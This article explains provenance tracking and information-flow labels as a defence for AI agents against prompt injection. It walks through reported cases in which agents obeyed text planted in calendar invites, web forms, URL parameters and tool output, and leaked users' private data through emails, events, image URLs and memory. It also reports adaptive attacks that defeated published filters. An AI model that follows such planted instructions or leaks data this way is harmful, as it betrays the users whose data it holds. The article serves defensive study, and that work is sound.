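# Provenance tracking for high-impact actions by AI agents

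## Why the origin of the data behind an agent's action matters

Provenance tracking is a security technique that records where the data behind each of an AI agent's actions came from, so that a program outside the model can decide whether to allow the action. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading their results. A tool call is a structured request to run a function with given arguments, such as send_email(recipient, body). The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) sorts tools into two kinds. Retrieval tools collect information, for instance by searching the web or reading a file. Execution tools change something outside the agent by writing files, sending mail or running commands.

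Problems arise when one task uses both retrieval and execution. Retrieval brings in text that strangers wrote, execution lets the agent act on it, and the model receives all its input as a single sequence of text. Security engineers call the places where data enters a system its sources, and the places where data leaves or takes effect its sinks. An agent's sources include the user, web pages, email, files, stored memory and other agents. Its sinks include sent messages, payments and shell commands. The provenance of a value that reaches a sink is the record of which sources it came from and which steps it passed through.

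People needed provenance records before there were AI agents. In 2008, an undated story about United Airlines' near-bankruptcy of 2002 appeared on the main page of Google News. Investors who didn't realize the story was old panicked, and the share price dropped within hours. *A Core Calculus for Provenance* (Acar, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) gives this as an example of a "provenance failure".

### One email, three possible histories

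A user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's web page and email the summary to her manager. The agent fetches the page, writes the summary and calls send_email(recipient, body). Sending an email is a high-impact action, meaning a tool call that sends data out, uses privileges or has effects that are hard to undo. The body has to come from the web page, but the recipient argument decides who gets the data, so it matters where the address came from, even if it looks plausible.

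- From the user's contact list, where the agent looked up the manager. The check lets the email go.
- From the supplier's web page. The check refuses the call, because a supplier has no authority to choose who receives this user's mail.
- The record shows no origin. Perhaps the agent took the address from an old note whose history nobody kept, or perhaps the model made it up. The check can neither clear the call nor condemn it, so the verdict is ambiguous and the system withholds the email: the message stays put until somebody supplies the missing evidence or the system refuses it.

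The address could be identical in all three cases. A supplier's page might well print the manager's real address as the customer's named contact, and the rule would then stop a harmless email because it judges a value by its history. Withholding a call when the record is missing may seem severe, but it keeps attackers from getting calls through by breaking records.

### How text on a page turns into an action

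The web page is suspect because of prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that an agent reads and the agent obeys it as an instruction. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. His *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) gives an example very close to the one above. A user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains a sentence claiming that the user wants private data sent to an attacker's address. Willison writes that there is a very good chance the model will send the data. He explains that text from every source ends up in one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and that models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Their behaviour also varies from run to run, so passing a test once proves little.

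Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside, which together let an attacker steal data. The email agent has all three because it reads the contact list, reads the supplier's page, and sends mail. Willison advises people who mix and match their own tools to avoid the combination entirely. This is sound advice, but an agent that can't read the web or can't send mail can't do this task. Provenance tracking is an attempt to keep all three capabilities and control how data moves between them.

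A case from January 2026 shows how an attacker's text can lead an agent to expose private data. *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes at length from the report by Miggo Security, the firm that found the flaw. An attacker sends the target a calendar invite with an instruction in its description. The instruction has no effect until the user asks Google's Gemini assistant an innocent question, such as whether there are any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini reads the calendar to answer, including the attacker's description. It then summarises the user's private meetings for the day, creates a new calendar event with the summary in its description, and gives the user a harmless reply. In many company calendars, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary. The attack was a demonstration by researchers, and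 the report names no victims. Miggo disclosed the flaw responsibly, and it was then fixed.

Few people would have listed "create a calendar event" as a dangerous action. The event's contents came from the user's own calendar, through a tool the user was authorized to use. The origin of the decision to create the event revealed the attack. The user had asked a question, and the only instruction to create an event came from a stranger's invite.

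A flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, comes closer to the email example. According to a news account on longform.social, text submitted through a form led an agent to take customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected lists and email them to an outsider. Microsoft has patched the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), the public catalogue entry, classifies it as command injection, which is closely related to the SQL injection that prompt injection is named after. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists its severity as 7.5 out of 10 and its status as "Not Exploited", so this too was a demonstration. The researchers found that the agent sent the data even when Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious, so the warning did little to protect customers.

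### Labels and how they combine

Ordinary permissions would not have stopped these attacks. The email agent is allowed to read the web, read the contact list and send mail, so each step passes its own check. In *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of three decades of research, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) explain that access control governs who may open a file but not what the reading program does with the contents afterwards.

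Information-flow control addresses what happens afterwards by attaching labels to data, carrying them through computation and checking them at the sinks. A confidentiality label marks who may receive a value, and an integrity label marks how much trust the value's sources deserve when an action depends on it. Sabelfeld and Myers credit Biba with observing that the two mirror each other, since confidentiality keeps information from reaching the wrong destinations and integrity keeps it from arriving from the wrong origins.

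The mathematics goes back to Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Her model has a finite set of security classes, a relation A → B, which means that information in class A may flow into class B, and an operator ⊕ that gives the class of anything computed from two inputs. If a₁, …, aₙ are the classes of the inputs to a computation, and b is the fixed class of the place where the result goes, the flow is secure only if

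a₁ ⊕ … ⊕ aₙ → b.

Denning argued that, under assumptions that the meaning of information flow more or less forces, the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which every two classes have a least upper bound. This is the lowest class into which both may flow, and ⊕ has to be the operation that finds it. She reasoned that it would be inconsistent to let data move from A to B and from B to C but not from A to C, since the data could go through B. A sum also has to be at least as restricted as each of its parts, because otherwise a program could remove the restrictions on a secret number by adding zero to it.

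The email example needs only two integrity classes, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Trusted data may go anywhere, so T → U holds, but untrusted data may not go where only trusted data belongs, so U → T fails. Combining two trusted values therefore gives a trusted value (T ⊕ T = T), while combining a trusted value with an untrusted one gives an untrusted value (T ⊕ U = U). The recipient argument accepts only T, so an address from the contact list is allowed and one from the web page is rejected. An address that the agent assembled from a name in the contact list and a domain on the web page is also rejected. Engineers call the U label taint. Once an untrusted source has influenced a value, the taint stays on it through every later copy and combination.

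Denning's model binds every object to a class, but an address with no recorded origin has none. A system with only T and U would have to file the address under one of them. Choosing T would be reckless, while choosing U would be safe but would lump a lost record together with a known attempt by a web page to choose the recipient. Because the two call for different responses, the ambiguous verdict is an addition to the classical scheme that keeps them separate.

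Confidentiality works by the same rule with different classes. Denning's example is a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records, where anything that combines medical with financial information may go only to places cleared for both. Similarly, a summary of a public web page is public, but if the agent had also drawn on a contract that only the purchasing team may read, the email body would take on the contract's label and could go only to someone on that team. A check on the recipient alone would miss this restriction. It can also miss leaks even when the recipient seems safe. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, relays a finding about a Microsoft agent that could email the user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain external images, which triggered requests to outside websites when the user opened the mail, and those requests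 could leak download links for the user's files.

So far the labels have followed data that somebody copies or combines. Denning called these movements explicit flows and distinguished them from implicit flows, which pass through a decision. Her example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b was not zero beforehand, anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even when the assignment doesn't run. An agent makes such decisions constantly. Suppose text on the supplier's page causes the model to send the summary to the finance director instead of the manager. The agent copies the director's address from the user's own contact list, so the address is labeled as coming from a trusted source, even though the web page determined which address the agent chose.

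Whether a check catches this depends on what kind of provenance it keeps. Acar and colleagues describe where-provenance, which names at most one place from which a value was copied, and dependency provenance, which collects every source location on which a result depends. For the director's address, where-provenance names only the contact list, so the check lets the email go out. Dependency provenance also includes the web page, so the check stops the call. But anything in a language model's context may have influenced anything it writes, so once the model has read an untrusted page, a cautious dependency record would mark every argument of every later call as untrusted, including the correct manager's address. Sabelfeld and Myers call this label creep, and they judged in 2003 that it made run-time labelling too restrictive to be generally useful. Most of the engineering in this field aims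 to find a workable middle ground between these two kinds of record.

All this machinery is meant to secure noninterference. For confidentiality, this means that two executions that differ only in their secret inputs must look identical to an attacker. For integrity, it means that two executions that differ only in their untrusted inputs must agree on the protected outputs. If the email task runs twice with different supplier pages, the body should change but the recipient should not. Because the definition compares runs, there is a limit to what a record of one run can establish. Sabelfeld and Myers likewise observe that confidentiality is a property of all the paths a program could take, not of any single path. They also warn that a system can damage integrity without any contact with the outside world, by computing something wrongly. This warning is quite relevant to language models. A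 model that misspells the manager's address after reading a clean contact list has damaged integrity without violating any flow rule.

### A known origin is not a permission

Even a complete record of where data came from does not settle what each source is allowed to decide. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a case from December 2026 in which a developer found that ordinary queries through the cloud provider's official command-line tool came back with a 7,153-byte block of text addressed to the AI agent running them. The text asked for the computer's login name, its public IP address, the agent's task and operating instructions, and other details that the queries did not need. The developer checked the connection and found a valid certificate for the provider's domain. Alibaba Cloud confirmed that the text was its own, described it as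 a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and said it would stop returning such prompts. There is no evidence that any agent handed over the data.

Here the data's origin was about as well established as it can be. The provider is a proper source for the state of the user's servers, so a check should accept a server's address from it, but the provider should not determine what an agent discloses about the user's laptop. A single trust rating per source cannot express that difference, so the label has to depend on which action, and even which argument of that action, the data would determine.

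A complete provenance record can also be wrong about where data came from. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a flaw that the security firm Varonis found in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, through which one click by the user could give an attacker emails, login codes and private files. The attack began with what Varonis calls parameter-to-prompt injection, in which, as the name implies, a parameter supplies text for the model's prompt. A tracker that attributes everything in the prompt to the user would have assigned the attacker's text the highest trust level.

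### Why text filters and the model's own judgement fall short

Provenance tracking is needed because filters cannot reliably spot malicious text, and models cannot be relied on to distinguish their user's instructions from text on a web page. Even a more accurate filter would miss attacks that contain no malicious text. Kim and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from malicious data injection, in which the attacker supplies a harmful value but no instruction. For example, if a supplier's page lists a false address under the manager's name, a filter has nothing to detect because the address looks like any other.

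Filters also do badly on the instructions they are meant to catch. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, where users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. The defences wrapped the input in protective prompts, trained the model on known attacks, put a separate detector in front of or behind the model, or relied on a secret that the attacker supposedly did not know. Most had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and used generous computing resources, their success rates exceeded 90% against most of the twelve. Two of the protective-prompt methods had let through as little as 1% of a standard fixed set of attacks, but let through more than 95% of the adapted ones. The success rate against one model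 trained to resist injection rose from 2% to 96%. Even the most resistant of the four detectors failed 71% of the time. The team also ran a contest in which over 500 people collectively succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, compared with 69% for the automated search.

The attackers had advantages that real ones might lack, such as seeing the detector's confidence score after each attempt in the detector tests. The researchers also caution against comparing the defences with one another, since the benchmarks differed. Still, an attacker needs to succeed only once, and Willison has a point when he says that in web security a product that catches 95% of attacks gets a failing grade. The study doesn't show that provenance tracking works, because none of the twelve defences tracked origins. A tracker should face the same kind of attacks before anyone trusts its results. The better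 inference is that the barrier belongs on the outbound channel. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, on another Copilot leak, says bluntly that prompt injection has no deterministic fix and that this channel is the only one of Willison's capabilities on which a vendor can realistically enforce anything.

Perhaps the model itself could take provenance into account if its sources were clearly marked. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*. In their opening example, an agent has to email a contract to Alice, and its context holds a trusted directory entry, a stale memory, and an untrusted note that names other recipients. The agent may well pick the right address, and an ordinary benchmark would count that as a success without showing whether the agent would have used the stale memory if the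 directory entry had been missing.

The researchers built 450 tasks, each a single next action with one correct answer. They examined the choice of tool and two arguments separately in each task, for a total of 1,350 targets. Every task had eight removable pieces of context. For each target, the researchers labelled a piece valid if its source had the authority to determine that target and the piece supported the right answer, and invalid if its source lacked that authority and the piece offered a rival answer. In the main experiment, they added one statement to the context and varied only a marker that declared its source trusted or untrusted. Across five open-weight models, changing the marker altered the action in 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with the right answer, and in 1.7% of cases where the statement supported the right answer.

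A model that takes account of source authority should react when a competing statement loses its authority, so a changed action is not necessarily a fault. The models mostly reacted in the right direction. When the competing statement went from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of targets turned from wrong to correct and 1.2% from correct to wrong. The remaining errors are more worrying. The models got 6.7% of targets wrong with no added statement and 9.5% wrong with an untrusted competing statement, even though the prompt specified which sources had authority. Without that written policy, the error rate was 14.9%. The policy helped some models more than others. Mistral's error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite's did not improve.

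Another experiment by Liao and colleagues comes closer to testing noninterference, though they don't present it that way. They removed one valid piece of evidence, then compared the model's action with and without the invalid pieces. The action differed in 24.6% of comparisons, but this figure overstates the problem because many of those prompts no longer contained enough information to settle the answer. A stricter count included only cases where the model was right with the full context, wrong without the valid piece, and right again when the invalid pieces were also removed. These made up 2.4%. In one such case, the user had authorised two bags on a flight, but an old preference was for four. Qwen3-4B answered two with the full context, four without the current authorisation, and two again when the old preference was also removed.

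These error rates come from tasks built to mix good and bad evidence, and they do not estimate how often deployed agents go wrong. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and stronger models may do better. The marker was only a line of text in the prompt, which is a weaker signal than a separate channel for untrusted data would be. However, the competing statements were stale records, neighbouring entries and stray notes, which no adversary had tuned as Nasr and colleagues tuned theirs. For an irreversible action, an error rate of several per cent under those mild conditions is a strong argument for a check that does not depend on the model's discretion.

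Such a check requires someone to specify which source may decide what, which may be hard, judging by the audit. Three outside annotators with PhD-level training relabelled 300 of the targets from a written guide. Their agreement was 85% on the basic question of whether a piece of context was an unauthorised competitor. Their consensus matched the researchers' labels in 79% of cases over the full set of labels.

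## Choosing which actions and which arguments to guard

Someone has to list the agent's sinks before anyone can specify which source may determine what. The list should include more than the tools whose names sound dangerous. For example, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) counts both following a link and sending information to a third party as sinks.

### Listing the sinks

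The procedure below has four steps. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, includes most of them in some form.

1. Write down every tool the agent can call, and next to each one what a successful call changes, what data it sends and who receives it.
2. Add effects that occur without a tool call, such as an image that the chat window loads or a note that the platform saves for later conversations.
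3. Look at the tools in combination, since the lethal trifecta arises from capabilities that may each be acceptable alone.
4. Repeat the exercise whenever a tool changes, because an update can give a read-only connector the power to write.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, propose recording these effects in "effect contracts", which a program can compare with the user's policy before a call runs. If a contract leaves out an effect, the program will miss it. They also point out that a tool can start forwarding data to an outside service without a change to its name or arguments, so reading its interface isn't enough to identify its effects.

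Fetching a web page is an easily overlooked sink because it looks like reading, but the request itself carries data outward. An attacker can induce an agent to request an address on the attacker's site with private data appended, then read the data in the site's logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites doesn't solve this. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and strict lists cause so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI instead lets ChatGPT fetch an address automatically only if a separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already seen that exact address on the public web. The crawler is unlikely to have seen an address that contains a user's private data.

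*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) offers some evidence of how much web requests matter. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of one model from two benchmarks and could link 29 of the 47 successful attacks to a particular action. A rule requiring approval before any write would have paused 18 of those 29 actions. A second rule, which also treated web requests as possible leaks once the agent had read data, would have paused all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have added only nine approval requests to the 1,895 already required by the first rule.

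The agent's reply to its own user belongs on the list of guarded actions, because data can leave without a tool call. Willison (2023) described how ChatGPT would display an image from any address the model wrote in its answer, so an injected instruction could make the model encode private data in the address and send it to an outside server. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Bing Chat had the same flaw, and Microsoft blocked most image loading in May 2023. Chat apps such as Telegram and Slack also fetch links to build previews, and the security vendor PromptArmor warns that this can leak data as soon as the agent replies, even if the user clicks nothing.

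Writing to long-term memory may send nothing out at the time, but it can cause harm when a later task reads the note. If the supplier's page gets the agent to save a false address as the manager's, next month's email may go to a stranger even if the agent never visits the page again. OpenAI's enterprise guide lists memory poisoning among the failures to test for because the harmful influence can persist across tasks or users.

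Handing text to another agent or to a hosted service is also a disclosure. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent has permission to read approved records to prepare a report, but that permission doesn't cover uploading the records to an analysis service or passing the draft to a second agent for review. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes and puts delegation last, after moving money and changing access permissions, because delegation amplifies what the agent can do.

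### Ranking the sinks

Guarding every sink equally would overwhelm the user with approval requests, so sinks need to be ranked by how far their effects reach beyond the user, what privilege they use or grant, whether anyone can undo the effects, and how long the effects last.

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, grades harmful actions from 0 to 6 by reach, privilege and reversibility. A completed action that affects only the user scores 2 if it is reversible and 3 if it isn't. An effect on another party or on shared data scores 4, giving someone new access scores 5, and a chain of increasingly harmful actions scores 6. One of his test runs shows why it is better to rank effects than tool names. A filter had removed send_email from an agent running on GPT-4o mini. The benchmark checked for an email to the attacker and recorded no successful attacks, even though the agent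 had invited the attacker's address to a calendar event.

The order of the scores is partly a convention. Deleting the only copy of a company's accounts would score lower than sending a stranger a calendar invitation, so a deployer should also consider how valuable the data is. The scale also doesn't treat persistence as a separate property. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) does, with a distinct type of excess privilege for making a permanent change when a temporary one would be enough.

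Reversibility is hard to judge. By Waghmare and Sufi's definition, an action is fully restorable only if somebody saved the earlier state in full, the person or agent acting can restore it without help, and nobody outside has seen the change. A sent email fails the last condition even if the sender can delete it. Their draft register covers 536 tools, of which 203 have some effect, and classes 115 of those as irreversible. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, only 75 matched the register, and 67 of the new ratings were more severe. The tools' own hints about whether they are read-only or destructive don't resolve the uncertainty, since classes derived from them differed from the register for 118 of 481 tools. Nobody has independently validated either set of labels. For a first ranking, adopting the more severe rating is reasonable wherever two people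 disagree.

For an office agent like the one in the email example, a first attempt might look like this, with the most serious sinks near the top.

| Sink | Who it reaches | Privilege | Can anyone undo it? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a file with an outsider | The outsider | Gives lasting access | The access, but not the disclosure | Until someone revokes it |
| Sending an email | The recipients | Uses the user's identity | No | Permanently |
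| Handing text to another agent | That agent and everyone it can contact | May pass on credentials | Rarely | Depends on the other agent |
| Fetching a URL or loading an image that carries data | Whoever runs the site | Usually none | No | As long as the site keeps its logs |
| Deleting a file with no saved versions | The user | Uses write access | No | Permanently |
| Writing to memory | Nobody at first | None at first | Yes, if someone notices | Through every later task |
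| Saving a private draft | Nobody | Uses write access | Yes | Until someone deletes it |

Actions through low-ranked sinks can together have serious effects. OpenAI's enterprise guide therefore suggests estimating the "maximum completed effect", the worst outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

### Why one verdict per call is too coarse

Even after the ranking has singled out send_email, guarding it as a single unit doesn't work. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this with two runs of a task much like the supplier email. The body comes from a web page in both runs, but the recipient comes from the user in the benign run and from the web page in the attack.

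Suppose a monitor gives each call a single trust level, the lowest among its arguments. The benign call gets the web page's level because of its body, and the attack gets the same level. Whatever its threshold, the monitor must either block both calls, which stops a legitimate email, or allow both, which sends the summary to the attacker.

Any check must allow or stop the whole call, because an action such as sending an email can't be partly carried out. The proof applies to monitors that decide after discarding the information about which argument the web page influenced. The record therefore needs an entry for each argument. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, also recommends this.

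### How PACT checks each argument

Fan and colleagues' monitor, PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts), gives each tool a contract that assigns a role to every argument. The role determines how trustworthy the argument's sources must be. The four trust levels, from highest to lowest, are TRUSTED for constants that the agent's framework generates, USER for what the user wrote, TOOL_OUTPUT for structured results from internal tools, and EXTERNAL for web pages, emails, retrieved files and outside services.

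| Role | What the argument does | Examples | Lowest level accepted by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Says where the action is directed | Recipient, URL, file path | USER |
| Command | Says what to run | Shell command, query that changes data | USER or TRUSTED, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Supplies a secret | Password, API key | TRUSTED |
| Content | Carries the payload | Message body, report | EXTERNAL |
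| Selector | Picks out an object | ID, filter | Depends on the tool |
| Control | Changes how the tool behaves | Overwrite flag, mode | A cautious default |

An argument is authority-bearing if it decides where an action is directed or what it does. Targets, commands and credentials are the clearest cases.

Every value v carries a provenance tag with three parts, ⟨O(v), τ(v), B(v)⟩. O(v) is the set of sources that contributed to the value, τ(v) is its trust level, and B(v) is the set of open obligations, which are requirements that something must still meet before the value can be used. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

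merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩.

When two values are combined, the result keeps all their sources and obligations and takes the lower trust level. Taking the minimum combines trust levels as ⊕ combines security classes in Denning's lattice. Keeping every source also preserves the value's history, so the monitor can still detect several steps later that a web page contributed to it.

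Just before a call runs, PACT checks each argument vᵢ against three conditions from the contract:

- τ(vᵢ) ≥ τᵢᵐⁱⁿ, so the value is trusted enough for its role.
- O(vᵢ) ∩ Fᵢ = ∅, so none of its sources is in Fᵢ, the set of sources forbidden for this argument.
- B(vᵢ) ∪ Rᵢ ⊆ Discharged, so the agent's system has met every obligation attached to the value and every obligation in Rᵢ, the set that the argument itself requires.

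If any argument fails a condition, PACT blocks the call, except where a contract lets a trusted procedure issue a release certificate.

Suppose the user typed her manager's address in the request. The recipient's tag is ⟨{user}, USER, ∅⟩ and the body's is ⟨{web page}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩. The recipient is a target and meets the USER requirement. The body is content and may be EXTERNAL, so PACT allows the call and the email is sent. If the address comes from the supplier's page instead, its trust level is EXTERNAL and PACT blocks the call.

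But in the running example, the user asked for "her manager" without typing an address, and the agent looked him up in the contact list. By default, PACT labels a structured result from an internal tool TOOL_OUTPUT, which is below USER, so it would block the correct address too. A deployer who wants the lookup to work has to explicitly raise the contact list to USER, and should first find out who can add entries to it. If the list automatically picks up addresses from incoming mail, a stranger can add an entry by sending an email. Raising the list to USER also makes it acceptable for other targets, such as file paths, unless the deployer adds it to those arguments' forbidden sources.

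PACT's scale also has no level for a value that the model made up. *ToolFence* (2026), a related system, has separate labels for values from the model, the user and each tool.

### What the tests of PACT establish

Fan and colleagues compared PACT with two earlier systems on 17 scenarios involving email, files, code, calendars and similar tasks. They used oracle provenance, so the monitors received the correct origin of every value instead of having to infer it. The error counts imply that nine scenarios were benign and eight were attacks.

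PACT classified all 17 cases correctly, for 100% utility (the share of benign cases allowed) and 100% security (the share of attacks blocked). The researchers' reimplementation of FIDES, which attaches trust and confidentiality labels to an agent's data, blocked three benign cases and missed five attacks, for 66.7% utility and 37.5% security. Their reimplementation of CaMeL, which separates planning from the processing of untrusted material, blocked every attack but allowed only three benign cases, for 33.3% utility.

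The comparison is weaker evidence than the percentages make it seem. Fan and colleagues wrote the scenarios and reimplemented the rival systems themselves, without trying to reproduce those systems in full. They designed the scenarios around the distinction that PACT makes. Given correct roles and origins, PACT gets a perfect score almost by definition, so the test mainly confirms that the code behaves as proved.

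It is also doubtful that CaMeL should count as a whole-call monitor. Zhou and Zhang describe it as tracking dependencies between individual values. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, built their own approximation of CaMeL, which checks arguments one at a time. It blocked none of the 200 benign tasks in their main test. In a smaller set it blocked 16 of 50, all of them requests that used an alias, such as "my manager", in place of the actual value. Blocking these requests is a real drawback, but it has a different cause from the one in Fan and colleagues' argument.

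The evidence for roles is stronger. In a controlled ablation, which removes one component at a time, removing PACT's roles cut utility from 100% to 40% and left security at 100%. Checking arguments separately is therefore not enough to preserve utility if the same threshold applies to all of them.

Fan and colleagues also tried uniform thresholds on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office-style tasks with injected attacks, where PACT had to infer roles and origins itself. Requiring USER for every argument gave 14.4% utility and 100% security. Accepting EXTERNAL for every argument gave 18.6% utility and 92.6% security, while PACT with roles reached 18.6% and 96.3%. On the benchmark's 97 benign tasks and 27 attack tasks, PACT therefore completed four more tasks than the strict threshold and blocked one more attack than the lenient one. These figures are also inconsistent with the paper's main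 results, which report the same 18.6% utility for PACT with the model Qwen-turbo but 100% security.

### Arguments whose role depends on the tool

An argument's name often doesn't show its role. A query is content when the agent types it into a search engine, but a command when it changes a database. A path is a target if the agent writes to that file, and may be content if it only appears in a report. An id may be a handle that a trusted tool issued, yet in delete_file(id) it determines which file is deleted. PACT handles such arguments tool by tool. It treats a path as a target in file operations, keeps the origin of the tool that produced an id, and blocks a query that might change data unless its origin is good enough.

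Sometimes knowing an argument's role isn't enough, and the check has to parse its value. Ameur and colleagues treat a database query as a selector and analyse its syntax. This analysis stopped all 34 attacks on queries, whereas their simplest check, which only compared recipients, participants, paths and endpoints with the user's request, allowed them all. The analysis also has to cover the functions a query calls. Waghmare and Sufi warn that even a query beginning with SELECT, the database command for reading, may have side effects through those functions.

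Mistakes about roles do the most damage when they are systematic. When Fan and colleagues deliberately mislabelled half the roles at random, PACT still had 88% security and 72% utility, with some help from backup policies. Labelling every target as content cut security to 40%, and labelling all content as targets cut utility to 40%. Automatic labelling isn't yet reliable enough to rule out dangerous errors. PACT's pipeline assigned 87.1% of roles correctly on 20 real tools, and Ameur and colleagues' version missed 25.9% of authority-bearing arguments in six third-party connectors.

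A person should assign the roles for the top-ranked sinks. This doesn't have to take long; for example, Fan and colleagues spent 75 minutes setting up contracts for the 15 tools in a seven-day trial.

### What a role check lets through

A role check does not stop harmful text in a field that its source is allowed to fill. PACT allows the supplier's page to fill the email's body, so the page can insert a phishing message that the manager will receive from a colleague's account. Ameur and colleagues measured this gap in their own system, IntentFlow, which checks each authority-bearing argument against both its origin and the user's request. Of 200 synthetic attacks, IntentFlow stopped all 134 that altered an authority-bearing argument, but 24 of the 32 aimed at content fields succeeded. The successful attacks included every one on subject lines, event descriptions and file contents.

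A message body can also contain another sink. The Copilot Cowork leak described earlier used external images in messages to the user's own inbox. A system can treat each address in the body as a separate target and track its origin, or remove the addresses before sending.

A value can also be wrong even when it comes from the right kind of source. In Ameur and colleagues' example, the user asks the agent to write to her manager, but the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. Nobody has injected anything and the directory is trusted, so the address passes a provenance check. A monitor that checked only provenance allowed all 50 such attacks in their test. IntentFlow blocked all 50 and allowed 50 benign tasks, but the researchers had given it a correct statement of what each user wanted. In another test, where IntentFlow had to match endpoints to a registry and blocked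 any it couldn't resolve, it allowed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests.

Finally, an attacker may only need to influence which tool the agent calls. Text on a web page could lead an agent to call a tool that deletes an archive or turns off a security setting, and each argument would pass the check if it were a constant from the agent's own framework. The Gemini calendar attack also depended on a stranger's text prompting the decision to act. Fan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from PACT's guarantee.

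*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes AuthGraph, a system that tries to cover both the tool and its arguments. AuthGraph works out what the user's request authorises in a separate context that untrusted material never enters. It then compares the result with a graph of what the agent actually did, and looks for tools and argument sources that don't match. Checking the tool alone would not replace checking its arguments. When Ameur and colleagues tested a monitor that only checked whether the user had requested that kind of action, all 200 of their attacks got through.

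## Tracking origin with labels that the model cannot alter

PACT's checks need a correct origin for every argument. Fan and colleagues supplied those origins themselves in their main comparison, but a running agent has to work them out, and the language model makes this hard. Ordinary code shows which strings it joins, but when a model writes an email address after reading a request, a contact list and a web page, nothing in its output shows which of them the address depended on.

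Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, therefore make the safe assumption that everything in a model's context may have influenced everything it writes. If the context holds n messages and tool descriptions with labels ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, then

label(output) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ,

where ⊔ does the same job as Denning's ⊕ and gives the lowest label that covers all the inputs.

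The software around the model keeps these labels. A wrapper around each tool labels whatever the tool returns, and the loop that carries messages between the model and the tools computes the combined label. An injected instruction may change what the model writes, but it can't change the label on the result.

Stored data is labeled in the same way. A tool's result gets the combined label of the call, its arguments and everything the tool may have read. Any place the tool may have written to gets that label too. If the agent saves its summary of the supplier's page to a file, the file becomes untrusted, and so does whatever a later task reads from it.

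For confidentiality, a label can be the set of people who may read a value, and the label on a combination of two values is the intersection of their labels. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both messages, everything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply to him. The rule would also hold back a reply to Marco that had nothing to do with sales.

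In the supplier task, the safe assumption leads to label creep and blocks even the correct email to the manager. Some researchers try to relax this assumption by estimating which inputs influenced an output. The designs below keep the assumption and restrict what the model that chooses the actions can read.

### The dual-model design of 2023

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and Willison assumes it may start obeying an attacker at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, stores results under names such as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the names.

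For the supplier email, the privileged model requests the web page. The controller fetches the page, stores it as VAR1, and returns that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller puts the page's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the output as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to email VAR2 to the manager. The privileged model chooses the tool and the recipient without receiving any of the supplier's text.

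Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only has to sort a text into one of several fixed categories, the controller can verify that the answer is one of them and pass it on. He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and worse to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also doesn't help a user who has been tricked into pasting an attacker's text into her own request.

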